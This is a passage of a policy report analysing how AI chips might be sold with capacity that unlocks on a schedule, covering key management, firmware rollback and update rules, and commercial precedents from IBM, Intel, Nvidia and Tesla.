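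To limit the damage, Petrie suggests using a different license key for each batch of chips. With four batches of 2,500, a thief with one key could unlock only a quarter of the holder's chips. Matrosov and Pagani point out that a company with many keys has more to track and protect. They found 7 different platform keys in Acer's firmware from 2021 to 2025, and 178 in Lenovo's. Separate keys are also awkward to combine with mask ROM, because each new key would mean changing the pattern the foundry prints. The designers could perhaps build several public keys into every chip and burn a fuse to select one for each batch.

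### Lost keys and companies that change hands

To guard against losing the license key, Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several countries or regions and strictly controlling who can enter the buildings that hold them. He also recommends hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that store a private key and sign with it internally, so the key never has to leave the device.

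Each backup of the key reduces the risk of loss but makes theft more likely. If four sites hold complete copies, a saboteur must reach all four to destroy the key, but a thief needs only one. Splitting the key into shares protects better against the two risks together. If five sites each hold one share and any three shares can reconstruct the key, a thief or a saboteur must reach three sites.

Secure modules don't prevent the people who control them from signing something in secret. Three of five parties could approve an early unlock for an ally, and nobody else would know until the chips sped up. Petrie and Aarne note that showing that a signature exists is easy, but proving that nobody made one would probably take evidence from every device that contains the private key. Each device could perhaps count its signatures and let the other parties inspect the count.

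If the issuer signed all the licenses at the start, losing the key would affect only replacement chips. Once it had signed licenses for every chip and a good supply of spares, the issuer might destroy the key so that nobody could steal it and unlock the chips early. Someone would still have to keep the chipmaker's root key to fix security flaws.

The root key is also a company asset, and a chipmaker could fail or change owners within three years. Insolvency would end security fixes and any signing of new licenses at each date, but it would not in itself stop a schedule in the firmware or cancel licenses the holder already had. The loss of security fixes would certainly concern the issuer, though the holder of a chip with a known flaw might not mind.

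A sale of the chipmaker seems more dangerous to the holder than a bankruptcy. The buyer would gain the power to rewrite the schedule, might have promised the holder nothing, and might answer to a different government. An administrator selling an insolvent chipmaker could transfer the key in the same way. The contract could bind any future owner, but only as far as the courts enforce it.

The two sides could deposit a copy of the root key with a third party, to be released if the chipmaker closed. Fixes could then continue after an insolvency, but a company that bought the chipmaker would still get the original key, and the copy could be stolen too. Requiring several parties to sign firmware from the day of delivery would address both problems, and the chipmaker's new owner would then get only one key out of five, or none.

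### What the holder can check

All of this assumes that the chips contain the keys and rules that both sides agreed on, which a buyer of ordinary chips has little way of checking. *International Security Applications* argues that commercial security designs are often not good enough for rival states, because chip companies rush to release products and their customers can't judge how secure the products are. It suggests using components from non-profit, open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. Both are designs for a hardware root of trust, the part of a chip that anchors the chain of signatures. Such projects usually have small budgets, which governments could easily increase.

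With an open design, the holder's engineers could read the circuit that checks licenses and look for a hidden way around it, though they might miss a subtle one. The paper mentions long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. It proposes that rival states review or write the design together and justify every choice, since one without a good reason would attract suspicion.

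Making the lock's design public doesn't determine who controls the lock. The same design works with either the chipmaker's key or five governments' keys, so the chip's holder would still have to find out which keys are in the finished chip.

Rival blocs that can't agree on one design could each supply a processor. In the paper's example, the device locks down if the two processors' outputs differ. That would work poorly for a scheduled unlock, because either bloc could stall a step by building a processor that disagreed in month 12. Petrie and Aarne mention three processors deciding by two-thirds vote. The k-of-n arithmetic applies here too, so any two processors could raise the cap or block an increase, but one dishonest supplier could do neither.

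Someone has to take chips apart to confirm that the foundry followed the design. Petrie proposes dismantling and imaging a random sample. *International Security Applications* gives an example in which inspectors test one chip in 1,000 and an attacker has slipped 1,000 altered chips into production. The inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one altered chip, but they would still have to recognize it as altered.

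The numbers are more favorable for the holder in the running example, because altering a few chips would gain an opponent very little. Someone who wanted to deny the holder its month-12 increase would have to alter a large share of the 10,000. The table shows how many chips the holder would have to take apart for a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip:

| Share of chips altered | Chips to take apart |
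|---|---|
| All | 1 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | About 300 |

If the holder dismantled 29 chips and found nothing wrong, it could be fairly confident that an opponent had altered less than a tenth of its stock. The inspection would use up 0.3% of that stock. The holder should pick the sample itself after delivery, because otherwise the supplier could include only good chips.

Sampling works best for keys in mask ROM, because they are part of the printed pattern and nobody can rewrite them later. A fuse that was blank at inspection could have a different value a year later. The holder also learns nothing from sampling about future firmware, which depends on who has the root key, not on how the foundry made the chip.

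Imaging is useful only if there is a design to compare the images with. A chipmaker is unlikely to publish the design of a whole AI chip, but Petrie and Aarne suggest confining the security functions to separate blocks whose design it could publish. The holder could then check the lock but not the circuits around it. Petrie and Aarne report that an Nvidia GPU contains 10 to 40 small processors, some of which run a system processor with "full access to everything in the GPU". If that processor obeys only the chipmaker's key, the chipmaker might be able to bypass a lock that has passed every inspection.

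## How firmware updates can cancel or protect the schedule

A chipmaker can cancel a schedule stored in firmware without a hidden bypass, by signing an update that leaves out the dates. Suppose version 6 of the firmware contains the table of caps in the running example, and the chips go from 25% to 50% in month 12 as planned. In month 20 the chipmaker releases version 7, which is identical except that the table stops at 50%. A chip that receives version 7 verifies the signature and runs it, so the steps at months 24 and 36 no longer take place. The holder still has a validly signed copy of version 6, but rollback protection stops the chips from loading it again.

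### Why the holder can't go back

Nvidia's *Rollback Protection* describes a version counter that software can raise but never lower. It is used on Jetson, the company's line of small computers for robots and other machines. Without such a counter, an attacker could install an old release with a known flaw, and the chip would accept it as genuine because its signature is still valid. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), which covers the security modules in cars, treats this protection as critical for vehicles that stay in use for more than 10 to 15 years. But the counter only compares version numbers, so it blocks a return to version 6 whether version 7 fixed a flaw or deleted a schedule.

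Some updates to AI chips already go only one way. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns customers using its security features on boards with Hopper chips, the H100's generation, that rollback from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier is not supported. (This may mean that a fuse blocks the older version, or only that Nvidia won't help anyone who tries to install it.)

A chip can also delay the point at which a firmware update becomes irreversible. Caliptra, one of the open-source designs that rival states might adopt for the lock, keeps the version it is running separate from the minimum version it will accept. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* gives the example of a release numbered 10 with a minimum of 7, so the chip can still go back to 7, 8 or 9. The deployer chooses when to raise the minimum permanently.

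If the holder made that choice, it could run version 7 for a few weeks, notice the missing dates and go back to version 6. If it never raised the minimum, it could exploit any flaw in version 6 indefinitely. If the chipmaker made the choice, version 7 could raise the minimum as soon as it started.

Nvidia describes another kind of version fuse, burned on its production line, that software can't change. A chipmaker that used only these fuses couldn't raise the minimum version on chips it had already delivered, so the holder could undo a hostile update by reinstalling version 6.

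Caliptra has a fuse that turns off version checking, according to CHIPS Alliance. The two sides could burn it before delivery to guarantee that the holder can return to earlier firmware. On an existing chip model, this would defeat the lock, because the chip would also accept firmware released before the lock existed. This approach could work only if the chip's root key had never signed unlocked firmware.

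### What happens when the holder refuses updates

The holder could instead refuse version 7. Nobody can push firmware onto chips in an isolated data center, and a holder whose chips already contain all the dates may need nothing more from the chipmaker. But refusing updates leaves flaws in place, including any that would release capacity early.

Suppose that in month 8 the holder's engineers find a flaw in version 6 that lets them set the cap to 100%. The schedule allows about 13,300 chip-years of work over the rest of the three years, and the flaw could give the holder 10,000 more. If the engineers found the same flaw in month 30, the holder would gain only 1,250 chip-years, because by then the chips are at 75% and the last step is six months away. The issuer therefore most needs a way to force fixes in the first year.

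A holder that falls behind on updates can also choose which flaw to exploit. Petrie points out in his 2024 design that a chip will run any signed release numbered above its minimum. If version 8 had a flaw and version 9 fixed it, a holder still on version 6 could read about the fix, install version 8 and stop there. One bad release stays usable indefinitely on chips that last updated before it came out. Petrie recommends thorough testing before each release. There is also a case for making as few releases as possible for locked chips.

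Refusing updates can leave a holder with faulty firmware. Nvidia says firmware 1.6.0 might make a GPU lose its connection to the rest of the server during startup in one security mode, and recommends 1.7.0 instead. Nvidia's *Version 595.58.03(Linux)/595.97(Windows)*, the release notes for a driver, tells users to check that their GPU's boot firmware is recent enough before upgrading. A holder that froze its firmware for three years might therefore also have to do without newer drivers.

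The issuer could add penalties for owners who don't update. Petrie suggests making updates a condition of the warranty, or of favorable treatment when the owner applies to buy more chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes blocking up-to-date chips from sharing advanced models with chips that can't attest to recent firmware. These penalties might persuade a commercial data center to update, but a state that stands to gain 10,000 chip-years would probably accept them.

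The issuer can compel a firmware update only if the chip stops working without it. Petrie and Aarne suggest periodic licenses that each specify a minimum firmware version. In a scheduled unlock, this would endanger the holder if the issuer signs a new license at each date. At month 24, the issuer could offer a license for 75% that works only on version 9, and version 9 could omit the month-36 step. The holder would have to give up that last step to get the one now due. If the issuer signs all the licenses at the start, it has to fix the minimum versions then too, so it can't use them later to force an unplanned update.

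### The flexHEG update rules at month 24

The most detailed published rules for compulsory updates are the flexHEG rules in an appendix to *International Security Applications*. All the approvers must sign each new ruleset, but some fraction of them can extend the current one. A chip whose ruleset expires locks down or falls back to a baseline.

These rules protect against restrictions that only some states want. Because any approver can block a new restriction, the system's tolerance for risk depends mainly on the most risk-tolerant approver. A scheduled unlock reverses this if each step needs a new ruleset, because the approver most worried about the holder, or most hostile to it, can then block the increase.

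Suppose the running example has five approvers and the current ruleset expires at month 24. One approver refuses to sign a new ruleset, while the other four will sign whatever keeps the schedule going. The result depends on whether the current ruleset covers only the 50% stage or already contains the later dates. The published rules don't include such a table of dates, so the last column is an inference, as is the 25% baseline.

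| Update rule | Cap after month 24 if the step needs a new ruleset | Cap after month 24 if the current ruleset contains the dates |
|---|---|---|
| All five must sign, and rulesets never expire | 50% | 75% |
| All five must sign, and chips lock down on expiry | 0% | 0% |
| As above, but one approver or a majority can extend the current ruleset | 50% | 75% |
| All five must sign, and chips fall back to a fixed 25% baseline on expiry | 25% | 25% |
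| Any four of the five can sign a new ruleset | 75% | 75% |

The holder gets its scheduled increase wherever the table shows 75%. For every three months that the refusal lasts, the holder loses 625 chip-years if it stays at 50%, 1,250 if it falls to the baseline, and 1,875 if its chips are locked down. With compulsory updates and no extension, the holder therefore loses three times as much compute from a single refusal as it would from a delay, even if the firmware contains every date in the schedule.

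The extension rule keeps the existing rules in force, including any schedule dates they contain. If the dates are in those rules, one friendly approver could be enough to keep the holder's schedule in force through months 24 and 36. If an extension needed a majority, three of the five approvers would have to refuse before the holder lost anything.

Secret extensions still endanger the issuer if the old ruleset is flawed. An ally of the holder could keep extending the flawed version while the other approvers believed all 10,000 chips had installed the fix. *International Security Applications* suggests making chips attest to their firmware version, but the owner could claim that some chips had been lost in transit. It also suggests keeping each approver's private key inside a device that numbers every signature, so that the approver couldn't secretly sign two conflicting versions. The details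 of this approach still need research.

If any four of the five approvers can sign a ruleset, one refusal can't block it, but four approvers could also sign one that omits the schedule's later dates. *International Security Applications* predicts that major states will demand a veto for this reason. A holder without a veto would have to trust that at least two of the five would refuse to cancel its schedule.

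*International Security Applications* suggests a one-month lifetime for the earliest firmware, so that the approvers can fix bugs quickly, and longer lifetimes once the firmware is stable. Short early lifetimes suit the issuer, since a flaw is worth the most early on. But monthly lifetimes require 35 renewals before month 36, compared with 11 for three-month lifetimes, and the approvers could refuse any of them. The expiry rule would also outlast the schedule unless the agreement ended it, so the approvers would still control a chip that had reached 100%.

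An approver also has less to lose by refusing here than in the published scheme, where a lockdown would stop every chip under the rules, including the refusing state's own. In the running example, a lockdown would stop only the holder's 10,000 chips, so an approver who refused would lose nothing directly. The two sides could restore some balance by putting a similar number of the approvers' own chips under the same ruleset.

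### Rules that bind later updates

A more direct protection would be a rule that no later update may remove the dates. Under the heading "Rules About Future Rules", *International Security Applications* says that limits on later rulesets could ease fears of abuse and make states more willing to accept majority voting. It also warns that such limits would be hard to build. One difficulty is expressing a rule such as "don't disadvantage particular states" precisely enough for a chip to check.

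Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe limits on future rulesets as a critical part of David "davidad" Dalrymple's original plan for flexHEG, but conclude that early versions most likely couldn't have them. Engineers would need a formal language for writing rules and a bottom layer of firmware that was correct from the start and that nobody could update. Even then, the people with power over the rules might not choose to give any of it up.

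A schedule avoids part of the difficulty because its rule is easy to express. From month 24, the cap must be at least 75%. A chip could quickly check a table of caps against that rule. But a new firmware version could contain the right table and never use it, and no simple program can determine how a large piece of firmware will behave in month 24. The fixed layer would therefore have to set the cap itself and prevent the updatable firmware from affecting it.

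The ratchet, which lets rules loosen but not tighten, is the only limit on future rules that *International Security Applications* considers relatively feasible. In its simplest form, with optional updates, it would also spare owners from later demands to report to an authority. But the paper argues that a ratchet would be unsuitable in many cases, because governments would often prefer to start with loose rules and tighten them as evidence of danger came in. They also couldn't add new kinds of control later, such as a license requirement aimed at one owner. The issuer in a scheduled unlock has already agreed to loosen the rules on fixed dates, so it gives up less by accepting a ratchet.

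Making updates optional doesn't guarantee that they will only loosen the rules. An owner might accept an update that fixed a serious fault but also removed the month-36 increase in permitted compute, if the fault was costing it more than the increase was worth. A holder should insist that fixes and schedule changes come in separate updates.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues also describe "binding commitments", which resemble a scheduled unlock. An owner places its own chips under a ruleset that it can't remove for a fixed time, and other parties can verify this. The holder in the running example could commit its chips to a cap of 25% until month 12, 50% until month 24 and 75% until month 36. When each commitment ended, its cap would lift without anyone's signature, so the refusal at month 24 would have no effect. Petrie and colleagues intended states to renew such commitments before they ran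 out. Letting them lapse on purpose to raise the cap is this report's inference from their design.

### Four ways to protect the dates

Each remedy below delivers the month-24 step under some conditions. They differ mainly in who can fix a flaw that the holder wants to keep.

| Remedy | Published or inferred | Does the step arrive if one approver refuses? | Can others close a flaw against the holder's wishes? |
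|---|---|---|---|
| Optional updates | Published as a form of ratchet, inferred for a table of dates | Yes, if the firmware already contains the dates | No |
| Schedule kept outside patchable code | Published for keys and startup code, inferred for dates | Yes, if no other firmware can slow the chip | Yes, except in the schedule itself |
| Unanimous consent to change dates | Published for all rule changes, inferred for dates alone | Yes, unless the firmware expires | Yes, if fixes need fewer signatures |
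| Baseline that rises with time | Fixed baseline published, rising baseline inferred | Yes | Yes, except in the baseline |

Optional updates are the cheapest of these and need no new hardware. They suit an issuer that trusts its firmware or can inspect the data center. *International Security Applications* considers a version in which owners attest to what they are running and other states threaten to retaliate against anyone who falls behind on updates. The issuer would learn that the holder had declined a fix, but might not learn whether the holder was exploiting the flaw.

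The open-source OpenTitan chip design is a partial precedent for keeping the schedule outside patchable code. Its first startup program and the public keys in it can't change after manufacture, so its designers keep that program as simple as possible. A circuit with three dates and a clock input could be similarly small.

A fixed circuit can release its own lock but can't make the rest of the chip run fast. Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* explains that after an Nvidia GPU resets, a security program checks separate firmware for several small controllers before loading it. One of these controllers manages power, and an update to its firmware could hold the chip at half speed in month 24 without changing the schedule. To prevent this, the designers would have to freeze all firmware that can slow the chip, or route all such limits through the fixed circuit. Freezing the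 power controller's firmware would be a serious drawback, because they could no longer update how it handles heat and faults.

Unanimous consent works best if it applies only to the dates. If it covered every update and the holder was an approver, the holder could veto the fix for the flaw it had found in month 8. Under Petrie and Aarne's idea of different thresholds for different updates, three of five approvers could sign a fix, for example, but changing the dates would require all five. The chip could keep the dates in a separate signed file and require all five signatures to change it, but three approvers could still sign a "fix" that made the chip ignore the file.

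The holder would have to read the code to catch an update that cancels the schedule. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect chip owners to be able to compile updates themselves from open source code. The holder could check that its compiled file matched the signed one, then study what had changed in the code. If it had test chips whose schedule ran a year early, it could also install each update on those first and see whether the later steps still opened. The agreement would need to allow time for these checks before the old version expired.

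The rising baseline looks like the best of the four in principle. The chip would have permanent, very simple firmware that applied the dated caps, and ordinary updatable firmware on top that expired after three months. If the approvers failed to renew the ordinary firmware at month 24, the chip would fall back to the baseline, which by then would allow 75%. *International Security Applications* suggests that a generous enough baseline could make extensions unnecessary, and without extensions the holder's ally could not keep a flawed version in use.

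Expiry would also deal with most flaws without the holder's cooperation. If the holder found a flaw in the ordinary firmware in month 8, it could exploit the flaw only until that version expired. Over three months, it would gain at most 1,875 chip-years, compared with 10,000 from a flaw that nobody could remove. The expiry check would have to sit in the permanent layer, where the flawed firmware couldn't switch it off.

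Under the published rules, each update specifies its own lifetime, so a hostile update could set the cap at 50% and never expire, and the chip would never reach the baseline. In their 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues suggest letting all chips revert to a permanently approved baseline, apparently without waiting for the current version to expire. To prevent a permanent cap, the holder would need either that right to revert or a maximum update lifetime built into the permanent layer.

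Expiry also needs a clock that the holder can't stop. A cycle counter meets this requirement because the chip can't work without counting. A beacon's signature can't enforce expiry, because the holder can keep it from the chip. If the firmware expired after three months' worth of cycles, a chip that was idle half the time would take six months to reach the limit, but it would have done no more work than a chip that ran constantly for three months.

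The baseline would be hard to build, and the holder could not be forced to install fixes to it. If someone found a flaw, the issuer could offer the holder something in return for installing a fix, such as bringing the month-24 step forward by three months, which would mean conceding 625 chip-years. A holder that meant to keep the agreement might accept, but one that had already found the flaw and could exploit it undetected would gain far more by saying nothing.

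## What happened to products sold with locked capacity

Companies have been selling hardware with part of its capacity switched off for about twenty years, and customers have unlocked it in the field. The published designs for AI chips have no such history. IBM has done this the longest, with its mainframes. Intel tried it twice with processors and seems to have given up both times. Nvidia locked one use of its graphics cards, and Tesla locked part of the battery in some of its cars.

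### IBM's mainframes

Mainframes are the large computers that banks and airlines use to process transactions. IBM often builds them with more processors and memory than the customer has bought, and sells the extra capacity later under the name Capacity on Demand. IBM's *System z Capacity on Demand User's Guide* (2009) reached its third edition in April 2007.

To unlock capacity, a customer orders a file called a record, either on IBM's website or from a sales representative. If an IBM business partner handles the account, the partner has to approve the order, according to IBM's instructions to partners. The customer then downloads the record to the Support Element, a small computer that controls the mainframe, and installs it. The machine keeps running while the capacity is added, according to IBM's guide for its z17 generation (IBM, 2025). Customers can't use the website to order extra hardware,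 so all the parts must already be in the machine.

A permanent upgrade has no end date. The customer can download the record early and leave it on the Support Element until it needs the capacity, but it can't order another permanent upgrade until data from the machine confirms that the last one is installed. Petrie suggests a similar rule to stop the owners of AI chips from stockpiling licenses. If IBM's rule applied to the running example, the holder could store the month-12 increase from the start but would have to return to the issuer for the other two.

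Temporary upgrades cover seasonal peaks, emergencies and tests, and their records expire. IBM (2012) explained in slides about an earlier generation that the extra capacity becomes unavailable at 23:59 GMT on the record's last day. Mainframes therefore already check the date before allowing capacity. IBM also began offering to load up to four temporary records at the factory, so a customer could receive the machine with the files that would expand it, much as if an issuer had signed the licenses at the start.

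IBM doesn't rely on the lock alone. One of its offerings lets a customer move capacity between data centers. In IBM's example, a company has three mainframes in Albany that normally run at 2,253 MSUs (millions of service units per hour) each and three in Buffalo that run at 278 each, so it owns 7,593 MSUs in total. If a hurricane threatens Albany, the company activates records that raise the Buffalo machines to 2,253 MSUs each, moves its work there, and turns the Albany machines down.

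The company has 24 hours to finish the move. During that time, all six machines could be at the higher level, for a total of 13,518 MSUs, 78% more than the company owns. The records seem to allow this, and IBM relies on monitoring to keep customers within the terms. Each machine logs every change to its configuration and sends the log to IBM within 24 hours, or the customer uploads it once a month. Self-reporting works for a bank that depends on IBM for maintenance, but an issuer dealing with a rival state could hardly rely on it so heavily.

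The program also provides the best evidence of what happens when an issuer stops issuing. IBM takes no orders for new records for one of its mainframes, the z16 A01, after 30 December 2026. Customers have until 30 March 2027 to download what they have ordered, and IBM then cancels the rest. What they can do after that depends on the type of record:

| Type of record | Last date the customer can activate it |
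|---|---|
| Permanent upgrade | No expiry, if downloaded in time |
| Temporary capacity, paid for afterwards | 28 June 2027 |
| Temporary capacity, paid for in advance | 31 December 2031, with renewals |
| Backup capacity for emergencies | The date in the record |

The z15 T01 reached the same point two years earlier, when IBM took its last orders on 30 December 2024. The cutoff for the z15 T02 was 29 June 2025, according to IBM. Owners who did not order in time may have working processors that can no longer be activated with a new record. Those who downloaded a permanent upgrade can still install it without IBM issuing anything further.

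In a scheduled unlock, a holder with all its licenses on file would be in the second owner's position. A holder that needed a new signature each quarter would be in the first owner's position, and might get less warning than IBM gave for the z16, whose cutoff it had published by May 2025, 19 months ahead. IBM also warns that downloading a permanent upgrade may raise a customer's maintenance costs from that day, so even a seller willing to supply licenses early may charge for one the customer isn't using yet.

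### Intel's Upgrade Service

Intel's first attempt was the Upgrade Service of 2010. The owner of a cheap Pentium processor could buy an activation code that unlocked more cache (fast memory on the chip) and Hyper-Threading, which lets each core work on two tasks at once. Killian's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* identifies the processor as the Pentium G6950. TechRadar's *'Widely panned' is an understatement! Intel kills pay-as-you-go hardware upgrades* reports that the specialist press and hobbyists reacted with hostility and that Intel soon dropped the service.

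Critics complained that buyers were paying a second time for circuits they already owned. A holder of 10,000 locked AI chips would have agreed to the lock in advance, so it might object less on principle.

### How Intel On Demand worked

Intel tried again with its Xeon server processors. In September 2021, engineer David Box sent the developers of the Linux operating system the first code for a feature called Software Defined Silicon. Box (2021) described it in *Documentation* as a way to activate processor features after manufacture. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Finalizes 'Intel on Demand' Pay-As-You-Go Mechanism for CPUs*, Intel renamed it Intel On Demand shortly before January 2023, when it launched the first processors that used it.

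Most of the locked features were accelerators, circuits that speed up particular jobs such as compressing data or searching a database. Intel also locked a security upgrade. Customers could buy a permanent license for a feature, or pay according to use through a hardware provider such as Hewlett Packard Enterprise or Lenovo.

Unlocking took three steps, which Linux kernel documentation (2022) sets out:

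1. The owner writes a key certificate to protected memory on the processor.
2. The owner writes a license, called a capability activation payload, to the same memory. The processor checks it using the key certificate and, if it is valid, changes its own configuration.
3. The owner switches the server off and on again to activate the feature.

The hardware checks the files and the Linux driver only delivers them, so a hostile owner would gain nothing by rewriting the driver. Petrie's firmware design depends on a similar check, and Intel had such a check in commercial processors a year before he published.

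The license format in Intel (2022) is also close to Petrie's:

| Field | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Type | 4 bytes | One-time upgrade or metered use |
| License ID | 8 bytes | Tracks the license, which could move to another processor |
| Processor ID | 8 bytes | Ties the license to one processor |
| Feature | 4 bytes each | Identifies what to activate |
| Reserved space | 28 bytes for each feature | Covered by the signature but ignored by the firmware |

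There is no field for a date. The reserved space could easily hold one, and an owner couldn't alter the date because the signature covers that space. But Intel would have had to write new firmware to read it, and the processor would have needed a trusted clock.

For metered licenses, Intel included a counter that only went up and measured how long the processor had been powered, by default in seconds. Separate counters recorded the use of each feature. The main counter had four bytes, enough to count seconds for 136 years. A chip with a scheduled unlock could use such a counter as its fallback clock. Intel's processors could also sign a summary of their licenses and meter readings. An issuer could use similar signed summaries to check how far a chip had progressed through its schedule.

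Who held the signing keys is less clear. The processor stores a hash of the server maker's key, which suggests that companies such as Lenovo had their own keys for signing licenses. Intel presumably certified those keys, since otherwise any owner could have created their own. If so, On Demand resembled the arrangement in which the chipmaker certifies an issuer's key, and either company could stop new licenses.

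According to Lenovo's *Enable Intel On Demand*, a customer who has paid receives a code by email, enters it on Lenovo's website with the processor's ID, and downloads an activation key. A customer with several keys must install them in the order it obtained them. If a processor breaks, the customer enters the IDs of the old and new processors, and the website generates a new key to transfer the features. Even with a permanent license, the customer therefore still needs the seller to issue a new key for a replacement processor, as it would for a replacement AI chip.

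### What became of On Demand

Intel never announced the end of On Demand. According to TechSpot, Intel archived the software's public repository on 10 November 2025, so the code is still available but Intel no longer maintains it. The Linux news site Phoronix noticed this and found that Intel had also removed most of its web pages about the program. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* concludes from this that Intel has abandoned the program. Killian adds that the later Xeon 6 processors don't have the feature.

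Poor sales are the likely reason, though nobody has published sales figures. TechRadar reports that large cloud companies didn't want to pay extra for features of chips they already owned, and that smaller buyers were unsure of the long-term cost. Tom's Hardware considers it unclear whether the program ever took off. None of the coverage mentions a technical failure of the lock. Killian hoped somebody would find a way around the lock before Intel ended support for the service, which suggests that no such method was publicly known.

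Archiving the repository shouldn't stop an owner from installing a license, because anyone can copy the driver and keep using it. Features that an owner has already activated permanently should also keep working, since the license is stored in the processor's memory. But an owner who wants to activate another feature, or move one to a replacement processor, needs a company that will still produce a license key the processor will accept.

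It is uncertain whether any company will. Lenovo's instructions were still online in July 2026, but web pages often outlast the services they describe. Intel (2026) lists 26 September 2025 as the last order date for some of the first Xeons to carry On Demand, but Intel doesn't appear to have given a date for ending activation. For owners, not having that date is in some ways worse than IBM's cutoff, because IBM's customers know the last day on which they can order and can buy before it.

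An issuer that signs licenses at each date could stop in the same quiet way, with no announcement that the holder could protest against.

### Nvidia's mining limit

In early 2021, gamers struggled to find graphics cards in shops because people were buying them in bulk to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that could then be earned by using computers to solve puzzles. In February, Nvidia released the RTX 3060, a gaming card that detected Ethereum mining and cut its speed roughly in half. Customers couldn't pay to remove this limit, and Nvidia wanted it to stay in place. This makes Nvidia a closer match than IBM or Intel for an issuer that would rather not release capacity.

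Nvidia said the driver, the card's firmware and the chip verified one another so that nobody could remove the limit. About three weeks after the launch, Nvidia itself released a test driver that left out the limit in some setups. It confirmed the mistake and withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating, so owners of existing cards could keep using it. From May, Nvidia shipped modified cards that needed a newer driver, which restored the limit only for new buyers.

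The driver was a genuine Nvidia release, so this could happen without breaking the chain of trust. If a chipmaker accidentally signed firmware without the cap, the holder of a locked AI chip could likewise install that version and then refuse updates.

Outsiders also tried to defeat the limit. By August 2021, mining software could recover about 70% of full speed on limited cards. In May 2022, NiceHash, a marketplace for mining, released software that restored full speed on most of them. The hackers who stole Nvidia's signing certificates earlier that year had also demanded that the company remove the limit. The limit hardly mattered after Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022.

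Nvidia's limit was completely defeated about 15 months after launch. If the holder in the running example defeated its lock at month 15 and ran every chip at full capacity from then on, it would gain 6,250 chip-years by month 36, on top of the 15,000 that the schedule allows. A cap on a chip's overall speed should be harder to get around, though, because it applies to every kind of work. Nvidia's limit had to detect mining and leave games alone, so miners could look for ways to make their work resemble something else.

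Developers of mining software defeated the mining limit on graphics cards with far fewer resources than a state has. They had a large pool of potential users, since millions of people owned these cards and could earn more with better mining software. A lock on 10,000 chips in one country would attract fewer attackers, but they might be better funded, and they wouldn't need to publish what they found. IBM's mainframes offer little guidance on this risk, because their owners have long relationships with IBM and much to lose from breaking its terms.

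### Tesla's batteries

In 2016, Tesla sold a cheaper version of its Model S car with a 75-kilowatt-hour battery that software limited to 60. The owner could later pay Tesla to remove the limit over the car's mobile connection.

In September 2017, as Hurricane Irma approached Florida, an owner trying to leave asked Tesla for more range. Tesla temporarily removed the software limit on battery capacity from cars in the evacuation area that had one, which gave each car roughly 30 to 40 extra miles. It restored the limit about a week later.

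The owners didn't have to install anything or prove that they were in danger. Tesla decided who would get the extra range and when it would end, and changed the cars remotely. A seller with that much control can respond quickly to an emergency, which a fixed schedule can't, but it can take capacity away just as easily. A holder of chips on an unlock schedule would therefore want to keep them off any network through which the chipmaker could change their settings, and would want any emergency increase to add to the schedule rather than replace a later step.

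### Whether any seller promised a release date

None of these companies seems to have promised publicly that locked capacity would open on a particular date without a further payment or decision. The dates IBM publishes are deadlines for ordering, downloading or using something. Intel's license format included no date for the processor to check. Nvidia set no date for lifting the mining limit, and the only date in Tesla's response to the hurricane was for restoring its own limit. A large bank could have negotiated staged increases with IBM in a private contract, and outsiders might not know.

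Most of the sellers had little reason to make such a promise. IBM, Intel and Tesla earned money when a customer unlocked something, so customers who were willing to pay didn't need to worry much about the company stalling. An issuer in a scheduled unlock may gain from every month of delay, so the experience of these companies is poor evidence of how it would behave. It is much better evidence that the mechanism works, since IBM has supplied upgrade records for at least five generations of mainframes, and Intel put license checks inside processors that customers could unlock without returning them.

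IBM's customers come closest to having a schedule. IBM's z17 guide explains how to schedule the activation of a temporary upgrade, so a customer that already has the record can choose in advance, for its own convenience, when the capacity will switch on. IBM charges for the upgrade under the usual terms. To turn this into a scheduled unlock, IBM would have to supply records for every step at delivery, fix the earliest date on which each would work, and give up the power to cancel them by later changing the machine's code.

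## What the unlocked compute is worth when the date arrives

Even if the seller opens every step on time, the holder could end up with much less than it had hoped for, because everyone else keeps buying chips in the meantime. In the running example, permitted compute rises fourfold in three years. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the leading AI clusters grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025. Three more years at that rate would make them 2.5³ ≈ 15.6 times as large. The holder's capacity relative to theirs would then be about 26% (4/15.6) of what it was on delivery day.

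The largest cluster in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, mostly H100s. A holder that received 10,000 H100s that month, capped at 25%, could use the equivalent of 2,500, or one-eightieth of Colossus's capacity. Three years later the holder could use all 10,000, but a leading cluster on the same trend would equal 3.1 million H100s, or 312 times as many.

A fourfold rise in three years is about 1.6-fold a year. According to Pilz and colleagues, the number of chips in the leading clusters and the speed of each chip both rose 1.6-fold a year. A rival could therefore keep pace with the holder without adding chips if it replaced its whole stock every year with the newest model.

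Other measures give different rates. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, reports that compute at the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its list of planned sites suggests slower growth, from 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, though the list includes only projects Epoch knows about. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's total stock of AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's fleet at 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 and 1.7 million in 2025.

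| What the holder is compared with | Growth a year | Growth in three years | Holder's relative share at month 36 (delivery day = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a single leading chip | 1.6× | 4.1× | 98% |
| Largest planned sites, 2026 to 2028 | 2.2× | 11× | 36% |
| Leading clusters, 2019 to 2025 | 2.5× | 15.6× | 26% |
| Largest single site since August 2024 | 3.3× | 35× | 11% |
| World stock of AI chips since 2022 | 3.3× | 36× | 11% |
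| OpenAI's fleet, 2023 to 2025 | 4.1× | 67× | 6% |

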